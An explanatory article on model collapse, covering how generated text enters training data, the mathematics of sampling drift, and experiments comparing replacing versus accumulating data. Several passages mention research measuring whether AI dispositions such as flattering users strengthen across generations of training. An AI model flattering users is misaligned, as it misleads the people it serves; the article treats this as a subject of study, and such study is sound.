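# Model collapse from recursive training on generated data, and whether it also changes models' values

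## How models come to be trained on generated data

Model collapse is the progressive degradation of generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, as each new model learns from material that earlier models produced. Researchers study what a model loses, keeps or amplifies when it learns from its predecessor's output. They first studied content, and they disagree about the results. Some found that rare words and images vanish and quality falls, while others found that the damage stops as long as developers keep the original human data. More recent work examines conduct, such as whether a habit of flattering users or refusing dangerous requests gets stronger or weaker from one model to the next.

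One round of the loop is a *generation*: developers train a model on data that includes its predecessor's outputs, and the model then produces data for its successor. *Real data* is data that people made or measured in the world, and *synthetic data* is data that a model produced. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at round t as a blend of the two:

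D_t = (1 − λ_t) · D_0 + λ_t · p_t

Here D_0 is the human data, p_t is the current model's output, and λ_t is the synthetic share of the training data. The next model trains only on human data when λ_t = 0 and only on the current model's output when λ_t = 1.

A training set in 2026 contains the output of many models from several companies, whereas the formula assumes a single model trained on its own output. Generated data also enters at different stages of training. Developers scrape it from the web, have models write documents, copy models' answers for a new model to imitate, or use models' judgements about which answers are better.

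### Text scraped from the web

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of public web pages collected at regular intervals. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million archived pages dating from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

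Other published figures are very different, partly because they count different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites and estimated that roughly 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The share is lower when older pages are included. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release.

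The age of the pages explains only part of the difference. For English-only pages of all ages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure, even though both teams sampled Common Crawl and ran the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew reports the raw share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, then corrected for false alarms and misses using labelled test sets and crawls from before 2022. The correction is sensible, but the result depends on how well those test sets resemble the AI text on the web. The share is clearly rising, but its level is therefore much less certain than their interval of 22.9 to 24.4% suggests.

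The share of AI text in a training set can differ from the quarter found among web pages, because developers filter what they scrape. AI text is less common on the sites a careful filter would favour. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, against 29.5% of .com pages, and on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked domains, against 27.5% from the least linked. But filters can also favour generated text by mistake. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of the chipmaker NVIDIA's language models, the developers say their quality classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative documents, such as advertisements, that another model had translated into English, and that they noticed this only after training had begun.

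### Documents written on purpose

Developers also commission synthetic text, in much larger quantities than enter training data by accident. One example is Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing the model's pretraining data. About 6.5 trillion was generated from web pages, 1 trillion was multilingual and 800 billion was code. The full mix held 20 trillion tokens, and the model was trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up around two fifths of it.

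DatologyAI selected good web pages and had a model rephrase each one, for instance as questions and answers, in a more teacherly tone, or in a denser form. Each document's facts therefore come from a source outside the training loop, while its wording, tone and emphasis come from the model. The rephrasing model need not be an earlier version of the model being trained. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to turn medium-to-high-quality pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. Dolezal and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether recursive degradation requires a model to train on its own output, or whether it persists when models train on text from other models.

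Some of this generated text deals directly with how a model should behave. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes models trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The developers made 20% of the question-and-answer rows call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They explain that without those rows, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer and the model would learn always to give one. Anthropic goes further and trains its Claude models on synthetic documents written to agree with a constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

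### Answers to imitate

After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, usually starting with *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. For example, if the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and the answer is "Blot it with a cloth; don't rub," training makes "Blot" more likely as the first word after the question, then "it" more likely after "Blot", and so on to the end of the answer.

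People used to write most such answers. Now a stronger model often writes them, a practice called distillation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as common among developers of open models. The data can come from many models. NVIDIA fine-tuned its 550-billion-parameter model of June 2026 on data from models by OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and others, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). This data included about 370,000 conversations in which an AI agent works at a computer terminal. The safety data began as 45,000 English examples with model-written responses, each following a policy matched to the prompt. Machine translation into six languages brought the total to about 135,000.

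NVIDIA filtered the output of its teacher models, dropping coding sessions in which the agent kept switching between edits and tests without making progress, and translations that strayed too far from the English. Choosing which outputs enter the next training set is called *curation*. Repeated curation can push a model in a particular direction, much as training on preferences does.

### Preferences and judgements

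The last route is *preference optimisation*. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, record which one is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. The generated data may be only the judgement of which answer is better. There are two common ways of doing preference optimisation.

The older method uses a *reward model*, a separate network trained on many such comparisons to score any answer. If it scores a polite answer at 2 and a curt one at 1, the standard formula gives a 73% chance that a judge would prefer the polite answer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common.

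*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate scorer. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l) ] ),

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, π the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref the reference copy's probability, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. Suppose the reference gives each of two short answers a probability of 10%, and training moves them to 12% and 8%. The bracket is then 0.405, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.673. A larger β ties the model more tightly to the reference.

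In this process, an earlier model may write the candidate answers or rank them, as *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) notes. Ranking by a model is central to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023. TDWI's short explainer *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes the steps: the model produces pairs of responses, another model judges which response better fits a written set of principles, and those judgments are used to train a reward model. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself writes training documents, conversations and rankings that can be used to train future versions.

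A judge's verdicts can pass on its tastes without adding any of its own sentences to the training set, because they determine which sentences the next model will favour. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on the later stages of training, because those stages mostly use newly generated or environment-based data. This is probably right about contamination from the web. But newly generated data usually comes from a model, so in those stages developers themselves create a feedback loop from one model to the next.

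### How to measure what changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible output, and these probabilities form its *distribution*. For example, a tiny model that only completes the sentence "My pet is a …" might produce "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 39% and "ferret" 1%. Rare outputs such as "ferret" make up the *tail* of the distribution.

Suppose we draw 100 sentences from this model and train its successor on them. The expected number of ferrets is one, but the chance of getting none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. This is *sampling error*, the chance difference between a finite sample and its source. If the sample had no ferrets, a successor that copied its frequencies would give them a probability of zero, and no later generation could bring them back unless outside data included them. This concern motivated the first collapse experiments, in 2023. With 1,000 sentences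 instead of 100, the chance of losing ferrets in one round drops below one in 20,000.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a text surprises a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) )

If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Low perplexity on human text means the model predicts that text well, but a model's own output can also have low perplexity because it is repetitive, such as an endless string of the same emoji. Roe and colleagues encountered this problem and added a version that scores short blocks of text without the words before them, so that repetition cannot artificially lower the score.

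*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions. For an original P and a successor Q, it is the sum over all outputs of P · log(P/Q), which is zero when the two match. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so two researchers measuring the same loss could report very different values. Suppose the successor says "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 40% and "ferret" never. The divergence is infinite, because the original sometimes said "ferret" and the successor cannot. With P and Q swapped, it is about 0.01.

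### Accuracy, diversity and dispositions

These tools describe distributions, and a loop can change a distribution in several ways that people care about separately. *Accuracy* is how often the outputs are right. *Diversity* is how much they differ from one another. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering users. Say that a judge scores four answers for flattery from 0 to 10, before and after one generation:

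- 1, 3, 5, 7 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. The variety has gone, and the average is still 4.
- 1, 3, 5, 7 becomes 3, 5, 7, 9. The variety is intact, and the average has risen to 6.

On the real web, too, AI text is linked to changes in some properties but not others. Dolezal and colleagues compared AI and human writing online and found that AI-written sites were more similar to each other in meaning, with an average similarity score 33% higher. They were also more positive, with a sentiment score of 0.70 against 0.34. But months with more AI text did not show significantly more factual errors or significantly less variety of style. These findings are correlations across 33 monthly samples of web pages, so they describe text that models could be trained on but cannot show how repeated training would change it.

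Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, cite earlier work in which models kept producing grammatical, confident text well after their facts had started to go wrong. In their own small fine-tuning test, however, they found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to synthetic data. They screen text for variety of vocabulary, loss of rare word sequences, and how closely several models agree on its predictability, but these checks would not detect a change in behavior or values.

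To find out whether training on generated data changes a model's values, researchers need to test its behaviour. Roe and colleagues had a judge model score answers for traits such as superstitious optimism. In some of their DPO runs, the trait grew stronger from round to round while the spread of likely outputs at first widened, which is nearly the reverse of collapse. Xie and Hu also distinguish inheriting a trait from collapse, because a model can inherit a trait from its teacher without performing worse, while collapse as they define it always harms performance.

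The separation is not complete, because a disposition can show up only in the tail, among a model's rare outputs. A chatbot may be asked for help with a nerve agent once in a million conversations, so its refusals of such requests make up a tiny part of its output. A sample of that output could easily contain none of them, and an average score for politeness or flattery would not show that they were missing.

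## The view that recursive training destroys rare content

In May 2023 six researchers at British and Canadian universities posted a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, that gave model collapse its name. The version published in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), divides the process into two stages. In *early collapse* a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution, where rare content lies. In *late collapse* its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Early collapse is easy to miss because the model's output can still look normal. For example, a model trained on text about pets could stop mentioning ferrets and still give sensible answers, so only a test that looks for ferrets would reveal the change.

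They trace both stages to three kinds of error, which can build up from one generation to the next:

- *Sampling error* is the main cause in their view, and it disappears only as the number of examples goes to infinity.
- *Expressivity error* comes from a model that is too simple for the data. Suppose the houses in a town cost either about £200,000 or about £800,000, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. It will generate plenty of houses at £500,000, a price nobody in the town has paid.
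- *Approximation error* comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over better ones even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

On its own, expressivity error causes loss only in the first round. If the first model fits a bell curve to the original data, the second fits a bell curve to data that already follows one, so it loses nothing more. Sampling error recurs in every round, which is why most of the theory is about sampling.

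### The Wikipedia experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, small even by 2023 standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity on that text fell from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another, and so on. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

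They compared two training setups. In the first, each generation trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and no original text stayed in the training set. The article gives the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This presumably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the first model scored 34, though the wording could also mean a rise from 20 to 28. In the second, each generation trained for ten epochs and a random 10% of the original data went into every new training set. These models degraded only slightly, so the experiment that made collapse famous also found that a modest share of real data prevents most of the damage.

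The average combines two opposite changes. Later generations wrote more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which is the narrowing that the theory predicts. But they also generated a growing amount of text that the first model would hardly ever have written. Shumailov and colleagues interpret these improbable sequences as accumulated mistakes. Their best-known example starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled sentences about church architecture. By generation 5 the continuation had become a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

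It is less clear how much of this comes from training on generated data itself. The team produced the text with a five-way beam search, which follows the five most likely continuations at each step and discards the others. Beam search avoids improbable text by design, so it would thin out the tail even if every model had learned its data perfectly. To test whether repetition was the cause, the team penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled, so repetition is an unlikely cause. But the penalty also pushes a model towards odd wording, so we can't infer from this test what plain random sampling would have done. The team also fine-tuned a small model instead of training larger ones from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

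The mathematical part of the article avoids this difficulty by assuming random sampling. It describes each new training set as a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous round's data, and the original data. The proofs then set the shares of the last two to zero. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in an *Author Correction*, fixed a misprint in this line, which had set the wrong share to zero.) Researchers call this approach *replace* because each generation's output replaces all earlier data.

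### Why the spread shrinks

The simplest case is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Draw n samples from it, estimate a new mean and standard deviation from those samples, draw n more from the new curve, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write one round as

μ_new = μ + (σ/√n) · z

σ²_new = σ² · χ²/(n − 1)

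where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve and χ² is the sum of n − 1 squared draws of the same kind. Since χ² averages n − 1, each round multiplies the variance σ² by a random factor whose average is exactly 1.

It may seem odd that the variance should go anywhere, given that average. The reason is that the factors multiply. Suppose the factor is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so that it averages 1. After one of each, in either order, the variance has dropped to 0.75 of its starting value. In the Gaussian case the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so after k rounds the variance in a typical chain is roughly

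σ² · exp(−k/(n − 1)).

The variance of any single chain goes to zero with probability 1, and a developer has only one chain. If we ran thousands of chains, their average variance would stay where it began, because a few chains with enormous variances would make up for the others.

If a model of adult heights starts with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and is refitted each round to 100 of its own samples, the standard deviation typically falls to about 6 cm after 100 rounds. If the mean has not moved, the share of people taller than 190 cm has then fallen from about one in 44 to less than one in 2,000, while the middle of the curve looks much the same. After about 450 rounds, the standard deviation is down to 1 cm.

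Meanwhile the mean drifts. Its first step is typically about 1 cm (σ/√n) up or down, and nothing corrects it back towards 170 cm. The steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, so the mean eventually settles, typically about 10 cm from where it started. The final model generates only people of that height.

How long this takes depends on n. Suresh and colleagues prove that the chance of σ still being above some small value ε after k rounds is at most

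(σ₀/ε) · exp(−k/(4n − 1)),

where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. The waiting time therefore grows in proportion to the number of samples. With a billion samples per round, sampling error would need something like a billion rounds to flatten the curve, and Suresh and colleagues themselves conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple settings when the estimates are close to optimal. This is a serious problem for anyone who fears that sampling error will soon wipe out the overall variety of AI text. It is much less of a problem for the claim about rare content, because the number that matters for a rare word is how often that word appears, and even a huge dataset contains many words that appear only once or twice.

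### How a rare word disappears

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out what happens to such a word. Suppose it makes up a share p of a collection of text. Each round, a model that copies the word frequencies writes M new words, and these replace a fraction r of the collection. If the rare word turns up K times among the new words, its next share is

p_new = (1 − r) · p + r · K/M.

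The expected value of K is M·p, so the word's share does not change on average, and the process is not biased against rare words. Each round adds noise to the share with variance r²·p(1 − p)/M, and this noise matters most for a word whose share is already close to zero. The probability that a batch doesn't contain the word is (1 − p)^M.

For a word with a share of one in a thousand and a batch of 1,000 words, the chance that it never appears is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance was about the same for the ferrets, at 1% of 100 sentences, because the expected number of appearances is one in both cases. In the other 63% of batches, the word's average share rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, which exactly offsets the losses in the batches where it is missing.

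The offsetting stops once a word's share reaches zero. Under full replacement, where r is 1, a word missing from one batch can never return, as with the lost ferrets, although a word that has doubled can still fall back. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared for good, calculated from this process for large batches.

| Expected appearances per batch at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
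|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

If the loop runs forever, the word either vanishes or becomes the only word left. Since its expected share stays at one in a thousand, it has a one in a thousand chance of being the only word left. Shumailov and colleagues reach the same result for any set of outcomes. Our first pet model would end up producing only dogs with probability 60%, only cats with 39%, and only ferrets with 1%.

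Riis notes that when r is 1, this is the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe how a rare version of a gene can die out in a small population even if it isn't harmful. The term used here is *neutral drift*, which means random change in frequencies from finite sampling alone. Riis separately discusses selection, in which some outputs are more likely than others to enter the next training set.

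In their 2026 review, Xie and Hu call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and report that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The theorem supports this for a closed loop. But a developer who still has the original text can restore a lost word at any time. Even inside the loop, if only half the collection were replaced, a word that the new text happened to omit would keep half its share.

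Real language models also differ from word counts because they almost never give a word a probability of exactly zero. Riis's example with longer phrases is probably closer to how they behave. Riis fitted a model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction that predicts each word from the two before it, and had it write 120,000 tokens a round for ten rounds. When the model met a pair of words it had no record of, it fell back on a shorter context. Rare word pairs disappeared over the rounds, so the model used the shorter context more often and its prose became more generic. Distinctive combinations of words are lost in this process, even though the individual words can all survive.

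### Keeping only the good-looking outputs

Neutral drift is slow when batches are large, but the case for collapse is much stronger if developers don't sample at random, and they seldom do. Image generators usually have a control that makes pictures look better by keeping them close to typical ones, and people who post AI images tend to post the good ones.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) built this preference into their experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name modeled on mad cow disease. They worked mainly with images and trained each generation from scratch, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs. They measured quality by precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, and diversity by recall, which is roughly the share of real images that the model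 could have produced.

They began with loops that contained no real data after the first generation. When they sampled at random, quality and diversity both fell. Faces generated by StyleGAN2 developed a faint cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with every generation, and a model of handwritten digits produced illegible scribbles by generation 10. When they favoured typical outputs, quality held steady or improved, but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed readable through generation 10, but by then the model was in effect producing a single version of each.

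The Gaussian example shows how large this effect can be. In their version, favouring typical samples means multiplying the variance by a number below 1 before drawing samples. At 0.7, the expected variance falls by 30% every round, leaving only 17% after five rounds. The height model, with its 100 samples a round, typically loses about 1% of its variance per round through sampling error. More data would slow the 1% loss but not the 30% loss. The setting works differently in an image generator, so the exact rate does not carry over, but a large dataset still does not protect against a preference for typical outputs.

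Alemohammad and colleagues also tested a loop that kept all the original face photographs in the training data and added a growing pool of generated ones. Quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly, and they conclude that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude instead that adding each generation's output to the real data avoids collapse. The face experiment ran for only a handful of generations, too few to show whether the decline would level off or continue.

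In another loop, every generation received new real data. With enough of it, the models' quality and diversity settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. A moderate amount of synthetic data helped, because it carried information from real samples used to train earlier models. In Rice Magazine's *AI's Mad Loops*, Richard Baraniuk, one of the researchers, warned that a few generations of recursive training could leave models "irreparably corrupted". His team's results support that warning only for loops without enough new real data.

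### When more data stops helping

Developers usually expect a model to improve steadily as they add data, along a curve called a scaling law. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how that curve changes when the data is missing its tail, the rare content.

Their simplest learner only memorises. It answers correctly about any item it has seen and wrongly about any other. Items follow a power law, so the i-th most common one has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. Now suppose that a generator produces only the k most common items, and the learner trains on T examples from it. Its error on real data is then roughly proportional to

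T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

The first term shrinks as the learner gets more data. The second term is the share of real cases that lie beyond the cut. It does not depend on T, because the generator never produces the items those cases concern. With β at 1.5 and k at 1,000, such cases make up about 2.4% of real cases. After some tens of thousands of examples, the learner barely improves, and its error stays near 2.4% however many more it receives.

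Sampling error alone cuts off the tail, because a generator trained on T₀ examples will have missed most items beyond a rank of about T₀^(1/β). For a million examples and the same β, that is around the 10,000th item. If each generation's data replaces the last, the extra error from sampling grows in proportion to the number of generations. Developers also cut the tail deliberately, commonly with a setting called top-p, which keeps the likeliest next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, and never chooses any of the rest. Top-p thus sets many small probabilities to zero, which weakens the objection that real language models never give a word a probability of zero.

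Dohmatob and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The tail is easy to see in this task because about 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1 and only about 0.6% have 10. When trained on clean data, the network learned new divisors in sudden bursts. When trained on data from an earlier model, it failed to learn some of those divisors, so the loss of rare examples reduced what the network could do.

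They also fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, with top-p at 0.9. The first round of generated text was still useful for training, but less so than the original, and the second round was much worse. This result is consistent with the one from the smaller OPT-125m. But top-p sampling, like beam search in the earlier experiment, removed part of the tail in every round, so this experiment also tests the combined effect of recursion and truncation.

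Mixing in just 2% of the original text reduced the damage considerably. According to the theory, if a fraction f of the training data is real, the memorising learner's error stays flat until the number of training examples, T, reaches about k^β/f, and then starts to fall again. With k at 1,000, β at 1.5 and f at 2%, this happens at around 1.6 million examples. From then on, the learner improves roughly as if it had only the real 2%. Full recovery also requires questions with a single right answer. For ordinary text, where many continuations are acceptable, a permanent gap remains as long as the mixture differs from human writing.

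In the same model, real data chosen to repair the tail restores the original scaling law if it comes from just beyond the cut. Data only from much deeper in the tail leaves a gap between the cut and the new examples, and makes no real difference.

### Diffusion models in 2026

Most of these results concern loops with little or no new real data. Two analyses from 2026 consider a more favourable case, in which fresh real data makes up a fraction f of each generation's training data. Both study diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

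Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculate how much past errors contribute to the current total. When the errors in each generation are small and die down over time, an error made m generations ago has a weight of (1 − f)^(2m), where f is the share of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations back still has 12% of its original weight. With 50%, it has about a millionth. In a test on ten-dimensional artificial data, samples scattered badly over 20 generations with 10% fresh data, spread somewhat with 50%, and stayed in place with 90%. The Gaussian derivation would lead us to expect the samples to bunch together instead, so drift away from the real data does not always reduce variety.

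In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) then assume that every model learns its training data perfectly. Some loss still remains, because developers stop the noise removal slightly early to avoid the last steps, which are numerically unstable. This leaves a little noise in every sample. The next generation learns that noise as part of the data and adds some of its own. With fresh data arriving each round, the process settles at a fixed, blurred version of the original distribution.

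The blur affects fine structure most. Khelifa and colleagues split the distribution into components of increasing degree d, where low degrees describe its centre and spread, and high degrees describe its tails and separate peaks. If t is the point at which the noise removal stops, the fraction of each component that survives in the end is

f · e^(−dt/2) / (1 − (1 − f) · e^(−dt/2)).

When t = 0.1, for example, training with 10% fresh real data preserves 49% of the strength of a degree-2 component and about 5% of a degree-20 component. With 50% fresh data, they keep 83% and 23%. More fresh data reduces the loss, but for a fixed t, the loss remains larger than that from a single generation unless all the data is fresh.

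They propose stopping the noise removal slightly later in each generation, so that t shrinks towards zero. In their theory, this brings the models back to the true distribution for any positive share of fresh data. This is likely to be harder in practice. When they ran eight generations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the images became smoother and lost fine detail, especially quickly when fresh data was scarce. Leftover noise cannot have caused this smoothing, because it adds speckle to an image. They attribute the smoothing to imperfect learning, which a better stopping point would not remove.

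## The view that keeping real data prevents collapse

Developers rarely throw away the text they used for their last language model when they train a new one. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use this pattern to challenge the early collapse experiments, most of which discarded old data at every round. They argue that discarding the data caused the collapse. They find that collapse doesn't happen under *accumulate*, a method that adds each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

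They define collapse as test error that keeps getting notably worse from one generation to the next. If the error levels off, they count collapse as avoided, even if the later models are somewhat worse than the first.

They also describe their setup as pessimistic, because it adds no new human data and doesn't filter the synthetic data. If every generation adds a batch as large as the original dataset, only a twentieth of the training data is real by generation 20, and that share keeps falling towards zero.

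### Why the error stops growing

Their proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs by giving each input a weight. Suppose the price of a house depends on ten features, such as floor area and age, plus some random noise. The first model estimates the ten weights from n real sales. It then prices the same houses itself, adding fresh noise to each price, and the next model learns from those invented prices. The first model's average squared error is

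E₁ = σ² · d/(n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of features. With 10 features and 111 sales, E₁ is a tenth of the noise variance.

Under replace, each model learns only from prices generated by its predecessor. It inherits all of the predecessor's error and adds a new, independent error of the same average size. The error at generation g is therefore g · E₁, as Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved.

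Under accumulate, the model at generation g learns from g equal batches. Taken together, the older batches point to exactly the weights that the previous model had, because that model came from fitting them. The new batch points to the same weights plus a fresh error. Since the new batch is only 1/g of the data, the weights move by only 1/g of that fresh error. Squaring turns this into an addition of E₁/g², so

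E_g = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 20 generations, the error is 20 times E₁ under replace and about 1.6 times E₁ under accumulate. In the house example, the error is twice the noise variance under replace and about 16% of it under accumulate.

Accumulate also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a third method, in which the dataset grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/g, which increases very slowly but has no upper limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁.

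| Generation | Replace | All synthetic, growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More data does help, but the error only has a ceiling if the older data stays.

The proof does not cover the loss of unusual examples, an important part of the problem for language models, which have to generate entire texts. In the proof, the houses are real in every generation and only their prices are synthetic, so an unusual kind of house can never vanish from the data.

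### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data in this experiment is therefore also synthetic, although it wasn't generated by the models being trained. Each generation of models produced a new dataset the same size as the original.

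The table shows the loss on held-out original stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
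| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

For the small GPT-2 model under replace, perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 over ten generations. The second row shows the effect of *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1.0, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.3, a word half as likely as another is sampled only a tenth as often. At this lower temperature, perplexity rose to about 19,000 under replace, while accumulate still kept the loss steady for four generations.

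With the accumulate method, the loss fell slightly, probably because later models made one pass through a growing dataset and so trained for longer. Longer training can't explain the whole difference between the methods, because the GPT-2 model's loss rose to 2.18 at generation 4 when it trained on an equally large dataset that was entirely synthetic.

Another comparison suggests that the synthetic stories were not very useful as training data. A model trained once on a fifth of the original dataset had a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic sets of the same size lowered the loss to 2.28 by generation 4, but training three times on the original stories lowered it to 1.99 with less training. Accumulating data did no visible harm here, but repeating the original data would have been a better use of computing time.

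The team then trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, on 40,000 examples. Over eight generations, the loss stayed roughly constant when synthetic data was added to the existing data. When synthetic data replaced the existing data, the loss jumped the first time the model trained on it and barely rose after that. The linear regression model predicts steady growth instead, so something other than sampling error probably caused most of the damage.

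The results for faces support the claim less strongly. The team used a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into a short code and learns to rebuild them from it. They trained it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and generated 163,000 new faces each round. When the new faces replaced the earlier training data, the model ended up producing essentially a single face. When the team added them to the earlier data instead, the error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

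The model could still rebuild a photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat, but it had almost stopped drawing glasses unprompted. This is a loss for anyone worried about rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that accumulating data "significantly slows" collapse in this experiment. That is weaker than their abstract's claim that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which image quality fell quickly even though old data stayed in the pool. Each round added synthetic data equal to twice the size of the existing pool. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

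### Does the bound hold for other models?

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) prove that the π²/6 bound holds beyond linear regression for a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers. With enough data, the errors of all these models follow the same bell-curve process from one generation to the next, so the same sum of 1/g² appears for each model.

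They express the result as efficiency, the share of the original real data that would be enough to do equally well. Under accumulate, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61%. Under replace, it is 1/g at generation g. If the first model was trained on 10,000 real examples, a model at any later generation under accumulate is at least as good as one trained on about 6,080 real examples. Under replace, the model at generation 20 is only as good as one trained on 500.

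The final layer of a language model is a form of logistic regression, so this result is more relevant to language models than one about predicting house prices. But the proof treats the inputs to that layer as fixed, while real training also changes the layers that produce them. Dey and Donoho also tested the final-layer case by training classifiers on top of existing image models. Test loss still rose when each generation's data was added to the earlier data, but more slowly than when it replaced that data.

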